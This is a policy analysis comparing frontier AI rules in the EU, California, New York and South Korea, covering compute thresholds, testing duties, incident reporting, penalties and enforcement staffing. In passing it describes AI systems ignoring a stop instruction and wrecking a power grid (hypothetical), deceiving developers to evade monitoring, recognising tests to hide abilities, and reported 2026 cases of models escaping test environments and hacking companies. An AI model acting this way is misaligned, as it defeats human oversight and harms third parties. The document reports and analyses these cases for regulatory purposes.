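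Keeping a product out of Europe is expensive for most companies, because every month of delay costs revenue and gives rivals time to win European customers. It makes more sense if the company expects to fix the legal problem soon or earns little from the product. A company that gives away its model's weights, for example, loses hardly any direct revenue by excluding Europe.

Delaying a model's release in the EU can protect Europeans from some harms, such as misuse of their personal data by the service, but it does much less to protect them from the model's dangerous abilities. If a model helps people write malicious software, a criminal in another country can use it to attack a hospital in Belgium even if Belgians can't subscribe to it. The Commission may also have little power over the model during the delay, because the developer has not yet put it on the EU market.

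### Developing models elsewhere

Most frontier developers already train their models outside the EU. This is poor evidence of arbitrage, because American and Chinese companies were well ahead before the AI Act existed and had the chips, staff and investors they needed at home. Running an AI system from abroad doesn't always avoid the Act, which covers some systems operated from outside the EU if people use their output inside it.

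A developer could avoid the Act's duties by not releasing its most capable model and using it only for its own research. A developer in Paris could do much the same as one in San Francisco, so moving abroad would add little.

The choice of country may matter more under other laws. A developer considering a large research centre in Europe might compare national rules on employment, data centres and criminal liability. If Italy adopts its draft offences for failing to put safety measures in place, some managers might prefer to work elsewhere. This is conjecture, and high salaries or cheap electricity could easily outweigh that concern.

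### When large markets raise standards elsewhere

Firms sometimes support or follow stricter rules than they have to. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", named after the state's strict limits on car emissions. A company that had already paid to meet those limits had a reason to support them elsewhere, since its rivals would then have to pay as well. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later wrote of a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because the European market is too valuable to give up and making one version of a product is cheaper than making two.

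The argument fits some of the duties on frontier models very well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the EU requires tests that cost €10 million, while other countries would accept €4 million tests. Once the developer has paid for the European tests, it saves nothing by ignoring the results elsewhere, because customers everywhere use the same model. If the tests show that the model gives useful advice on making weapons, the developer will probably retrain it for everyone. Keeping the dangerous version for other countries would mean maintaining two models and explaining why.

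Strict rules in one place are less likely to change what a company does elsewhere if it can cheaply treat countries differently. A developer can add an age check in one country, switch off a feature in another and choose a separate launch date for each. When the Digital Markets Act made Apple allow other companies' app stores on the iPhone, Apple did so in the EU but not in the United States. Strict European rules are therefore more likely to improve what a model is trained to do than the terms on which people outside Europe use it.

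There is some evidence that large developers accept European standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatories have to assess and reduce the risks of the model itself, so people outside Europe should benefit too. But several of these companies had published their own safety policies before the Code existed, so it is hard to tell how much the EU changed.

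The diesel scandal supports both sides of the argument. Enforcement in one large market helped people in another, since the American discovery of the cheating led Germany to order a recall of 8.5 million cars across the EU, as AJOT reports. But the EU was also one of the world's largest car markets and had its own limits on nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen broke those limits despite the market's size, while the authorities that approved the cars failed to notice the cheating.

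## Different thresholds, tests and deadlines for one model

The EU, California, New York and South Korea all expect frontier developers to look for and manage severe risks, but they differ on which models they cover, who checks the tests and how quickly the developer must report an accident.

### Which models count

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the detailed duties in the EU. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the AI Act.

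The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats many of California's definitions word for word.

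South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers high-impact uses, generative AI and "high-performance" AI, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). In July, the country revised the Act's enforcement decree. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) describes changes to public procurement, support for start-ups and research institutes, but none to frontier safety.

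California and New York set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. South Korea also uses 10^26, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The developer of a model trained with 5×10^25 operations therefore has frontier duties only in the EU.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the EU threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to raise the threshold or to consider models' capabilities as well as compute.

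Even if jurisdictions set the same compute threshold, they could still disagree about which computation counts toward it. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 counts the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. If a developer spends 9.5×10^25 operations on training and another 10^25 on generating the data, the total is 1.05×10^26, which exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 only if generating the data counts as part of the training run.

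California and New York also set a revenue threshold, and only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the full set of duties. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents, but the civil penalties in both laws apply only to developers above the threshold.

### What the developer has to test and publish

The Code sets the most demanding testing requirements by far. Before release, the developer must examine four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks. Its methods must be at least "state-of-the-art" and include open-ended testing, which can reveal behaviour that a question set does not cover.

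To bring out what the model can do, testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse it, give it the tools it would have in real use, and guard against it deliberately underperforming. Under the Code, 20 business days is adequate for most tests.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must treat the missing evaluation as a reason for more caution.

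The developer sends the results to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the release date. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples let the AI Office check, for instance, whether a low score reflects a harmless model or broken test software. The developer generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

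SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but it does not prescribe any test. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It could lawfully report that none did. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly's *SB 53*, but the final law does not. New York dropped its audit requirement too, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

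New York's framework rule is slightly stricter than California's. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. A New York official might use this wording to reject a vague framework that California had accepted. Large developers must also file a statement of their owners and contacts with a new office in New York's financial regulator, renew it every two years and share the office's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

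South Korea requires the operator of a high-performance system to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report to the science ministry on how it does so.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations, as a presumption | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | At least 10^26 |
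| Annual revenue | No threshold, but simpler duties for small firms | Full duties above $500 million | Full duties above $500 million | No threshold |
| Evaluations | State-of-the-art tests of four named risks and any others identified | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Risk assessment throughout the system's life |
| Outside assessors | Required, with two exceptions | Optional, but the developer discloses their role | Optional, but the developer discloses their role | Not required |
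| Published documents | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report | None specific to frontier safety |
| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No fixed number of days in the Act |
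| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum penalty is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. South Korea's maximum is too small to influence such a company on its own, and for now the ministry is barely using it. Yoo reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025) that the ministry had promised to suspend fines temporarily, and the law firm Shin & Kim says the grace period will last at least one year. The ministry can also issue corrective orders, which may matter more to a developer that wants to keep selling in the country.

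### Tests by the British and American institutes

Developers also voluntarily let governments test their models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both called AI Safety Institutes until 2025, test models under agreements with companies. They can publish findings and advise the developer, but the agreements do not give them the power to stop a release.

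In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They covered the same broad subjects, including biology, hacking and software development, but their tests differed. For hacking, the American team used 40 public challenges, while the British team used both public and private ones. Public challenges let anyone repeat the test and compare models, but a model may have learned the answers during training, so private challenges are a useful check.

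These tests can reduce the work that the law requires. The Code defines an independent evaluator as a person or organisation that is financially independent of the developer and outside its control, and this definition does not exclude a government institute. A developer could plausibly count the British institute's tests as the outside evaluation the Code requires if the institute had enough time and access and its work met the Code's other standards.

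### A serious incident on day 0

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue has signed the Code and trained a model using 3×10^26 operations. In 2027 it sells the model in all four places. An electricity company in Spain uses the model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The agent ignores an instruction to stop and permanently wrecks the control system for part of the grid, and a technician dies. The developer learns of its model's involvement on day 0.

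| Latest day | Recipient | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An appropriate authority, such as the police | A warning under California and New York law, if the incident still puts people in imminent danger |
| 2 | The AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | An initial report, because of the damage to critical infrastructure |
| 3 | New York's new AI office | An incident report |
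| 15 | California's Office of Emergency Services | An incident report |
| 30, then every four weeks | The AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | An update, if the incident is unresolved |
| 60 days after the incident is resolved | The AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | A final report with an analysis of the causes |
| No fixed day | South Korea's science ministry | An account of the incident in its reports on risk management |

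The death alone would have given the developer ten days to report to the AI Office, but the report on the grid can also cover the death. The developer must also report to California and New York, even though the accident happened in Spain, because their definitions of an incident do not depend on where the harm occurs. New York's law requires only that the model be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

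The deadlines may start at different times. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Under the Code, the developer has to report even a suspected link between the model and the damage if the link is reasonably likely. A developer that treats an incident as discovered only after a full investigation could meet California's deadline and miss the other two.

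The accident may also require a new assessment of the model. The developer must update its Model Report if the incident undermines its earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable. If the developer then releases a substantially modified version, it must publish new transparency reports in California and New York.

The company that built the grid system may have to report separately once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply in December 2027. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes draft guidelines that would have the company report most incidents under existing rules for critical infrastructure, provided those rules are equivalent. The AI Act's reporting duty would then cover only violations of fundamental rights.

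Other incidents would lead to fewer reports. If thieves copied the model's weights from a Californian data centre and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within five days, because the Code treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach. It would not have to tell California at that point, because theft of the weights is reportable there only if it results in death or injury. California might therefore learn of the theft later than the AI Office, or not at all.

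Conversely, a model might deceive its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, without harming anyone yet. If this happens outside a test designed to provoke it, the developer must report it to both American states. The AI Act defines a serious incident by the resulting harm, so the developer may not owe the AI Office an incident report. The two sets of rules therefore cover different warning signs, and a developer that followed only one would leave a government without useful information.

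### What one document could cover

One incident report could satisfy the EU, California and New York if the developer finished it within two days. Under the Code, the report covers the dates, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the developer's response and any advice to authorities. California and New York require only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer could add the last two items to its European report and send it to all three jurisdictions.

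The company's lawyers might still prefer separate versions of the report. A report under the Code is not an admission of wrongdoing, but SB 53 contains no such statement. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws but let officials share them with other parts of government. Sending the states a short report and reserving the details for the AI Office would take a little more work but expose the company less.

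The developer could also write a single safety framework, giving the AI Office the full text and publishing a version without trade secrets or dangerous details. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, hosts a framework that marks which passages come from the Code or the AI Act. The same marking would work for the American laws, which cover much the same subjects.

California and New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer promises in a shared framework to use outside evaluators, as the Code requires, and then does not, it could be fined in both states, even though neither requires outside evaluators. This makes the European commitments more enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to keep the American framework short and put their more ambitious promises in a separate document.

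A developer can also use one document about a model in several jurisdictions. Both states accept a system card, the technical description that developers usually publish with a model, if it contains the required information. The public summary of a Model Report could serve as that card with some additions. The developer could also submit the same quarterly summary of risks from internal use to both states. New York's ownership statement and the report to the Korean ministry would remain separate, but the Korean report could reuse much of the risk assessment.

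### Is there a true conflict?

Complaints about "inconsistent" evaluations can refer to three problems. Authorities may repeat the same test, such as a set of 500 biology questions. They may use different tests for the same risk, as the British and American institutes did for hacking. Or one authority may require what another forbids, so that a developer cannot comply with both.

The four sets of rules do not appear to force a frontier developer to break one law in order to obey another, and no documented case shows a developer in that position. Where the rules differ, a developer can meet the earliest deadline and the strictest standard, although this takes money and time.

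Some clauses prevent conflicts with other rules. The European Commission's Code requires an unredacted Model Report unless national security laws that apply to the developer require redactions. A company could therefore withhold classified details of a weapons test from the AI Office without breaking the Code. California's SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect public safety or comply with other laws, as long as they describe and justify the redactions. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

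Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* warns that the Code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures "may conflict with existing processes". A company can resolve that kind of conflict by changing its processes. A developer would face conflicting legal demands if, for example, the AI Office ordered it to hand over a test result, the American government classified that result, and the Code's exception did not apply. This is possible because the EU and the US are concerned about the same weapons risks, but it remains hypothetical.

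Conflicts of judgement are more likely. The AI Office might consider a model's safeguards adequate while another government's testers think them weak. The developer could usually satisfy both by strengthening the safeguards. It would struggle to do so only if one authority objected to the stronger safeguards, perhaps because they made the model refuse too many harmless questions from medical researchers.

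### Why authorities can agree on a rule and disagree on a result

Two governments could adopt the same rule, such as "do not release a model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks", and still reach opposite decisions about the same model. Each has to choose the test tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the person or software that grades the answers, and any of these choices can change the result.

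A test's result can depend on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model solves a certain hacking task in 10% of attempts. An authority that gives it one attempt will usually record a failure. An authority that gives it ten has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of seeing at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Ten attempts are more realistic if a criminal can retry freely, while one is more realistic if the first failure sets off an alarm.

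Government institutes have studied these problems together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science), which they launched in November 2024. In its first joint exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, the network tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether its answers about a supplied text contained made-up facts.

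Singapore led the second exercise, which tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Both people and a language model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grader both varied with the language and the type of harm. The participants concluded that testers need culturally appropriate translations and clearer instructions for human graders.

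In 2025 a third exercise examined agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests rather than on the models' scores. Grading an agent is harder than grading an answer, because an agent may avoid leaking a customer's file only because it failed to open it. An authority that checks only the outcome would call that agent safe, but one that reads the whole sequence of actions might not.

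These exercises are better evidence of why results differ than of how much. The AI company Hugging Face gave a clearer idea of the size in 2023, when it compared three teams' versions of one multiple-choice exam, all run on Meta's LLaMA 65B. Two versions gave a score of about 64%, and the other gave 49%. The versions used slightly different prompts and different methods of reading the answers. One compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, while another compared the probabilities of the full answers.

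A gap of 15 percentage points could easily decide whether a model crosses a safety threshold. This gap comes from an ordinary knowledge exam given to an older model, so it does not apply directly to tests of dangerous abilities. But those tests are usually more complicated and require testers to make more choices.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Two authorities might then get the same reassuring result because the model recognised both tests, and their agreement would be poor evidence that the model was safe.

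### When a second test is worth the cost

A second test costs more in evaluators' fees, takes up the developer's staff time and adds some risk of leaks. It can also delay a release. Three teams that each need 20 business days will take 12 weeks if they work one after another, but four weeks if they work at the same time.

The benefit depends mostly on whether a second team would make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If m is that chance and r is the correlation between the teams' mistakes, the probability that both miss it is:

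m² + r × m × (1 − m)

| Relationship between the teams' mistakes | Correlation | Chance that both miss the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 9% |
| Partly related | 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Identical | 1 | 30% |

A team that runs the same questions with the same software on the same version of the model will be close to the bottom row. It may catch a typing error or a dishonest report, but it will miss anything the questions don't cover. A team with different experts and methods will be closer to the top.

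Suppose also that 5% of new models have such a dangerous ability and that a second test costs €2 million. A second team whose mistakes are unrelated to the first team's would find a danger the first one missed in about 1% of models (5% × 21 percentage points). The test then pays for itself if each such discovery prevents at least €190 million in damage, or about €380 million if the teams' mistakes are partly related. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a second test looks worthwhile if these invented numbers are roughly right. It looks less worthwhile if few missed dangers would lead to a catastrophe. If only one in ten would, each catastrophe prevented would have to save at least €1.9 billion, even if the teams' mistakes are unrelated.

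Each additional team helps less than the one before. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, the second team reduces the chance of missing the danger by 21 percentage points, the third by 6.3 and the fourth by 1.9. More tests also mean more false alarms. If each team has a 5% chance of wrongly calling a safe model dangerous, two teams together have a 9.75% chance of at least one false alarm. This supports using two or three teams that work differently rather than having every country test every model.

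### Accepting another authority's tests

Mutual recognition means authorities accept each other's work instead of repeating it. An authority can accept another's decision, as in a passporting scheme, or accept only the test data and decide for itself. Sharing test data seems better for frontier models, because governments may reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept even when they use the same evidence.

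Chemical safety already works this way. Under an OECD system that began in 1981, a member country must accept safety data from another member if the laboratory followed the agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice. Governments inspect the laboratories, and each still decides whether to allow the chemical. The OECD has estimated that the system saves more than €300 million a year, partly by avoiding repeat animal tests.

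AI testing is not ready for a system that broad. An AI developer may change its model between two tests, whereas chemists can send another laboratory the same substance. An authority that accepted foreign results would need to know the exact model version, the active safeguards, the tools, the number of attempts and the grading method, and to see samples of the raw answers. The Code's rules on Model Reports already require most of this information, so they could be the basis for a common format.

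Mutual recognition of tests works best when a test is well established. For a new danger, it could spread one authority's mistake to all the others. It could also stop a country from adding a test that the shared standard lacks, as Germany found when it wanted to check whether insulation smoulders. Authorities could accept each other's routine tests and spend the time they save on new ones.

SB 53 gives limited recognition to federal standards. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's rules on incident reports. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to those rules and be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require a report to California. A developer chooses this alternative by telling the office, and then breaks California law if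 it doesn't follow the federal standard.

This last rule matters because the federal text can be mere guidance. According to Snow's *Nobody is governing AI* (2026), the federal government had spent three years producing orders, frameworks and guidelines on AI, none of which had become law by June. If California designated one of them, a voluntary federal standard would become binding on any developer that opted for it. New York has a similar clause but requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. This is better for oversight, because the state learns of the incident and the developer only has to send one more email.

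Both clauses cover only incident reports, so developers would still have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports. The clauses also cover only federal standards, so California cannot use its clause to accept a report written for the AI Office, even one that arrives 13 days before California's deadline, and neither state can use its clause to accept a report written for the other. Extending the clauses to foreign and other states' rules would remove much of the repeated paperwork without weakening any safety duty. The White House's proposal for Congress to supersede state AI laws, by contrast, could remove the duties as well.

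## Missing authorities, small teams and information that does not reach them

Frontier developers cannot choose a lenient supervisor for their models in the EU, but oversight can still be weak if a supervisor doesn't exist, has too few staff or learns of a problem too late. The EU had all three problems in 2026. Uneven national implementation caused some of them, but the others would have existed under a uniform system too.

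### Which states have named an authority

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name its authorities under the AI Act and a single point of contact for the public, the European Commission and other governments. In March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 states, according to Marcelin. The latest version, in the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, also has eight and marks three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting final adoption. Germany, France and Poland have no entry.

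The list may understate progress, since it has no entry for Finland, which had an AI law in force by June. That same month, artificialintelligenceact.eu counted designated authorities rather than contact points and found clear designations in nine states. By either count, at least two-thirds of the states had not clearly finished work that was due in August 2025.

Denmark started early, with its law of May 2025. The government then proposed another bill to set up supervision, but it lapsed because of the general election in March 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). When the Act's transparency rules began to apply in August, the responsible ministry was still working out who would supervise them. It hoped to reintroduce the bill early in the next parliamentary year.

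### What stops when an authority is missing

The AI Act applies directly to companies, so a Danish company must label a deepfake whether or not Denmark has chosen an authority to check. But Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that a person who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The industry group DI Digital also objected, saying that companies cannot postpone compliance until parliament is ready and need an authority to advise them.

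Without a market surveillance authority, nobody in the country can use the Act to demand a system's documentation, data sets or source code, order the provider to fix the system, or impose a fine. Authorities elsewhere must tell other member states about the measures they take, but a state without an authority has nobody to follow up. A missing contact point also blocks the formal route for asking the AI Office to investigate a developer's chatbot. National authorities can ask the Act's scientific panel for expert help, so a state without one lacks that option too.

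The AI Office still supervises frontier models and the systems their developers build on them. It has opened three confidential reporting channels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone can use the Complaint Tool to report providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The Whistleblower Tool is for people who work with providers of systems or models, and the third channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model. A person in Copenhagen can therefore complain to the AI Office about a frontier developer's own chatbot, but not about a customer-service bot from an unrelated software firm.

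This gap already matters for some serious harms. Suppose a small company uses a freely available image model to build an app that undresses people in photographs. The Act has banned such apps since 2 December 2026. The AI Office would not supervise this one, because the company did not make the model and the app is not part of a very large platform. In Italy, the national authority could order the company to withdraw it. In a state with no authority, the victim would have to rely on other laws, through the police, the courts or the data-protection authority.

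The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a state that fails to name an authority, but the process is slow. The Court of Justice fined five states over the whistleblower directive more than three years after they missed the deadline.

In *Implementing the AI Act* (December 2024), Meyers expected national regulators to interpret the Act differently, fight over jurisdiction and struggle to find staff who understood AI. Those problems may still arise, but the more basic problem so far is that many states have not finished choosing their regulators.

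### Late states and the postponed rules

Delays in some countries also affected the others. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months and its duties for AI in regulated products by a year.

The European Parliament and Council give part of the explanation in a recital of the amending law. They say compliance was a heavier burden than expected because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, as were the national arrangements for governance and certification. Although Italy had named its authorities, an Italian job applicant must therefore wait longer for protection from a faulty recruitment tool, partly because other countries were slow.

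It is hard to say how much of the postponement was the member states' fault. European standards bodies write the standards, so these would have been late even if all 27 states had been punctual. Worries about competitiveness also slowed the Act, according to a *New York Times* article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Lawmakers might well have postponed the duties anyway. But the postponement sets a bad precedent, because a government that is slow to implement the Act can now hope that the deadline will move.

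### How many people supervise the models

Central supervision of frontier models avoids the problem of missing national authorities, but the central team is small. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July 2026.

Other published figures differ slightly. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament before enforcement began that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. On 31 July the Associated Press reported that the office was adding 38 people (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Adding 38 people to the existing 36 would have roughly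 doubled the team. But the *New York Times* still put the safety unit at about 40 in late September, so the 38 were probably either the existing team or recruits who had not yet arrived.

If the full safety duties fall on 5 to 15 companies, as the chairs of the Code's safety chapter assumed, a team of 36 could assign two to seven people to each company, but only if it did no other work. Those people would have to read the company's safety reports, follow its updates, investigate incidents and sometimes test a model themselves.

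The team can get help from independent evaluators, hired experts, the scientific panel's 60 members and its new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. But officials still have to judge the quality of a developer's evidence. In an open letter supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, three civil society groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including how much compute a developer used and how its model performed in tests (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

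In another open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts called for 160 staff by 2030, as reported in AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Czech article predicts that, with 36 people, the AI Office will mostly react to complaints instead of checking companies systematically. Relying on complaints would work reasonably well for a chatbot that hides that it is a machine, because users can notice, but badly for a dangerous ability that the developer never tested for, since nobody outside the company may know about it.

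More money would help, though hiring would remain difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the office's €46.5 million with the £100 million Britain's AI institute started with, and reports that at least two AI Office employees had moved to the British institute. EU institutions also normally hire only EU citizens, which excludes many experienced researchers in London and San Francisco. The 2026 amendments urge the Commission to give the office "adequate" resources, including enough permanent technical experts, but they set no number and leave funding to the normal budget procedure.

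Dividing the work among member states would make the shortage worse. If each of the 27 states wanted a team of 36, the EU would need 972 specialists. Pooling specialists in Brussels makes better use of the few available, but the whole EU then depends on one team to notice a dangerous model.

### Who learned what about the 2026 incidents

In the week of 20 July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data sets. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests.

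Anthropic may have been unaware of its incidents for months. An unsigned online account, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, reports that the company searched its old test records after OpenAI's disclosure and found incidents dating back to April. If that is correct, the authorities would not have learned of them in the spring even under a strict duty to report known incidents.

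Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). British members of parliament also seem to have relied on public reports. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), they asked the AI minister about an escape that had been "widely reported". The letter does not show what Britain's own AI testers knew.

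When OpenAI made its disclosure, the Commission could not yet compel an answer, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. Detailed rules on model evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Until then the AI Office depended on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers explain their safety practices. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office still prefers to start with these dialogues and uses its formal powers if they are not enough.

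The AI Office seems to have made different requests for information in August and October, so the two dates in published accounts are probably both right. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

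The August requests covered general compliance, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The Commission asked how developers prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Some developers did not receive the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The Commission sent separate questions on copyright to more than 30 companies.

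Virkkunen mentioned the same safety subjects in speeches on 9 and 14 October, without naming a company, so she was probably describing the August requests. The requests about the incidents followed documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily. The AI Office judged those documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

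News reports also use "investigation" for different stages. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the companies were expected to face investigations, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The investigation reported in October was therefore a preliminary inquiry, and formal proceedings had not begun.

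| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Week of 20 July | OpenAI confirms that its models entered Hugging Face's systems |
| 31 July | Anthropic discloses that its models hacked three organisations |
| 2 August | The Commission gains power to enforce the rules on models |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests, on general compliance |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
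| By 14 October | The AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests |
| 4 December | Bloomberg and Reuters report that formal investigations are planned |
| 6 December | The decision to open them may still slip to January |

About twelve weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the first reports of formal requests to the two companies. Some of that delay is reasonable, since the AI Office had no powers for the first two weeks or so and was already receiving voluntary documents. But it is long compared with the ten days Italy's data-protection authority took to act against ChatGPT in 2023.

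### Does the AI Act cover tests inside a company?

Even a well-staffed AI Office might lack power over both companies' July incidents. The incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that Article 2(8) of the Act exempts them as research, testing or development done before a model goes on the market.

That argument is strongest for a model the developer has never released and much weaker for one already on sale. Stan describes one of OpenAI's two models as its flagship. If OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, the exemption would be hard to apply.

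The Commission may also argue that the escape shows a failure to assess risk properly, according to the people who spoke to Bloomberg. Article 55 supports this view because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, which can be well before release. Duties that begin during development would be odd if the Act ignored everything that happened before a sale. A developer could reply that these duties concern models on their way to the EU market and do not cover experiments that never become products.

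Article 2(8) does not exempt tests in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, which discusses medical AI, warns that the boundary between laboratory research and real-world use is blurred. A hospital that tries out a diagnostic system on patients may have crossed it. But the exception for real-world tests probably won't help the Commission much, because in the Act such testing means a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not plan for its models to enter another company's systems.

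The incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August, so a developer could also argue that the Commission may not fine it for anything it did before then. The Commission would have a better case if the same weakness in the developer's security or risk assessment continued after that date.

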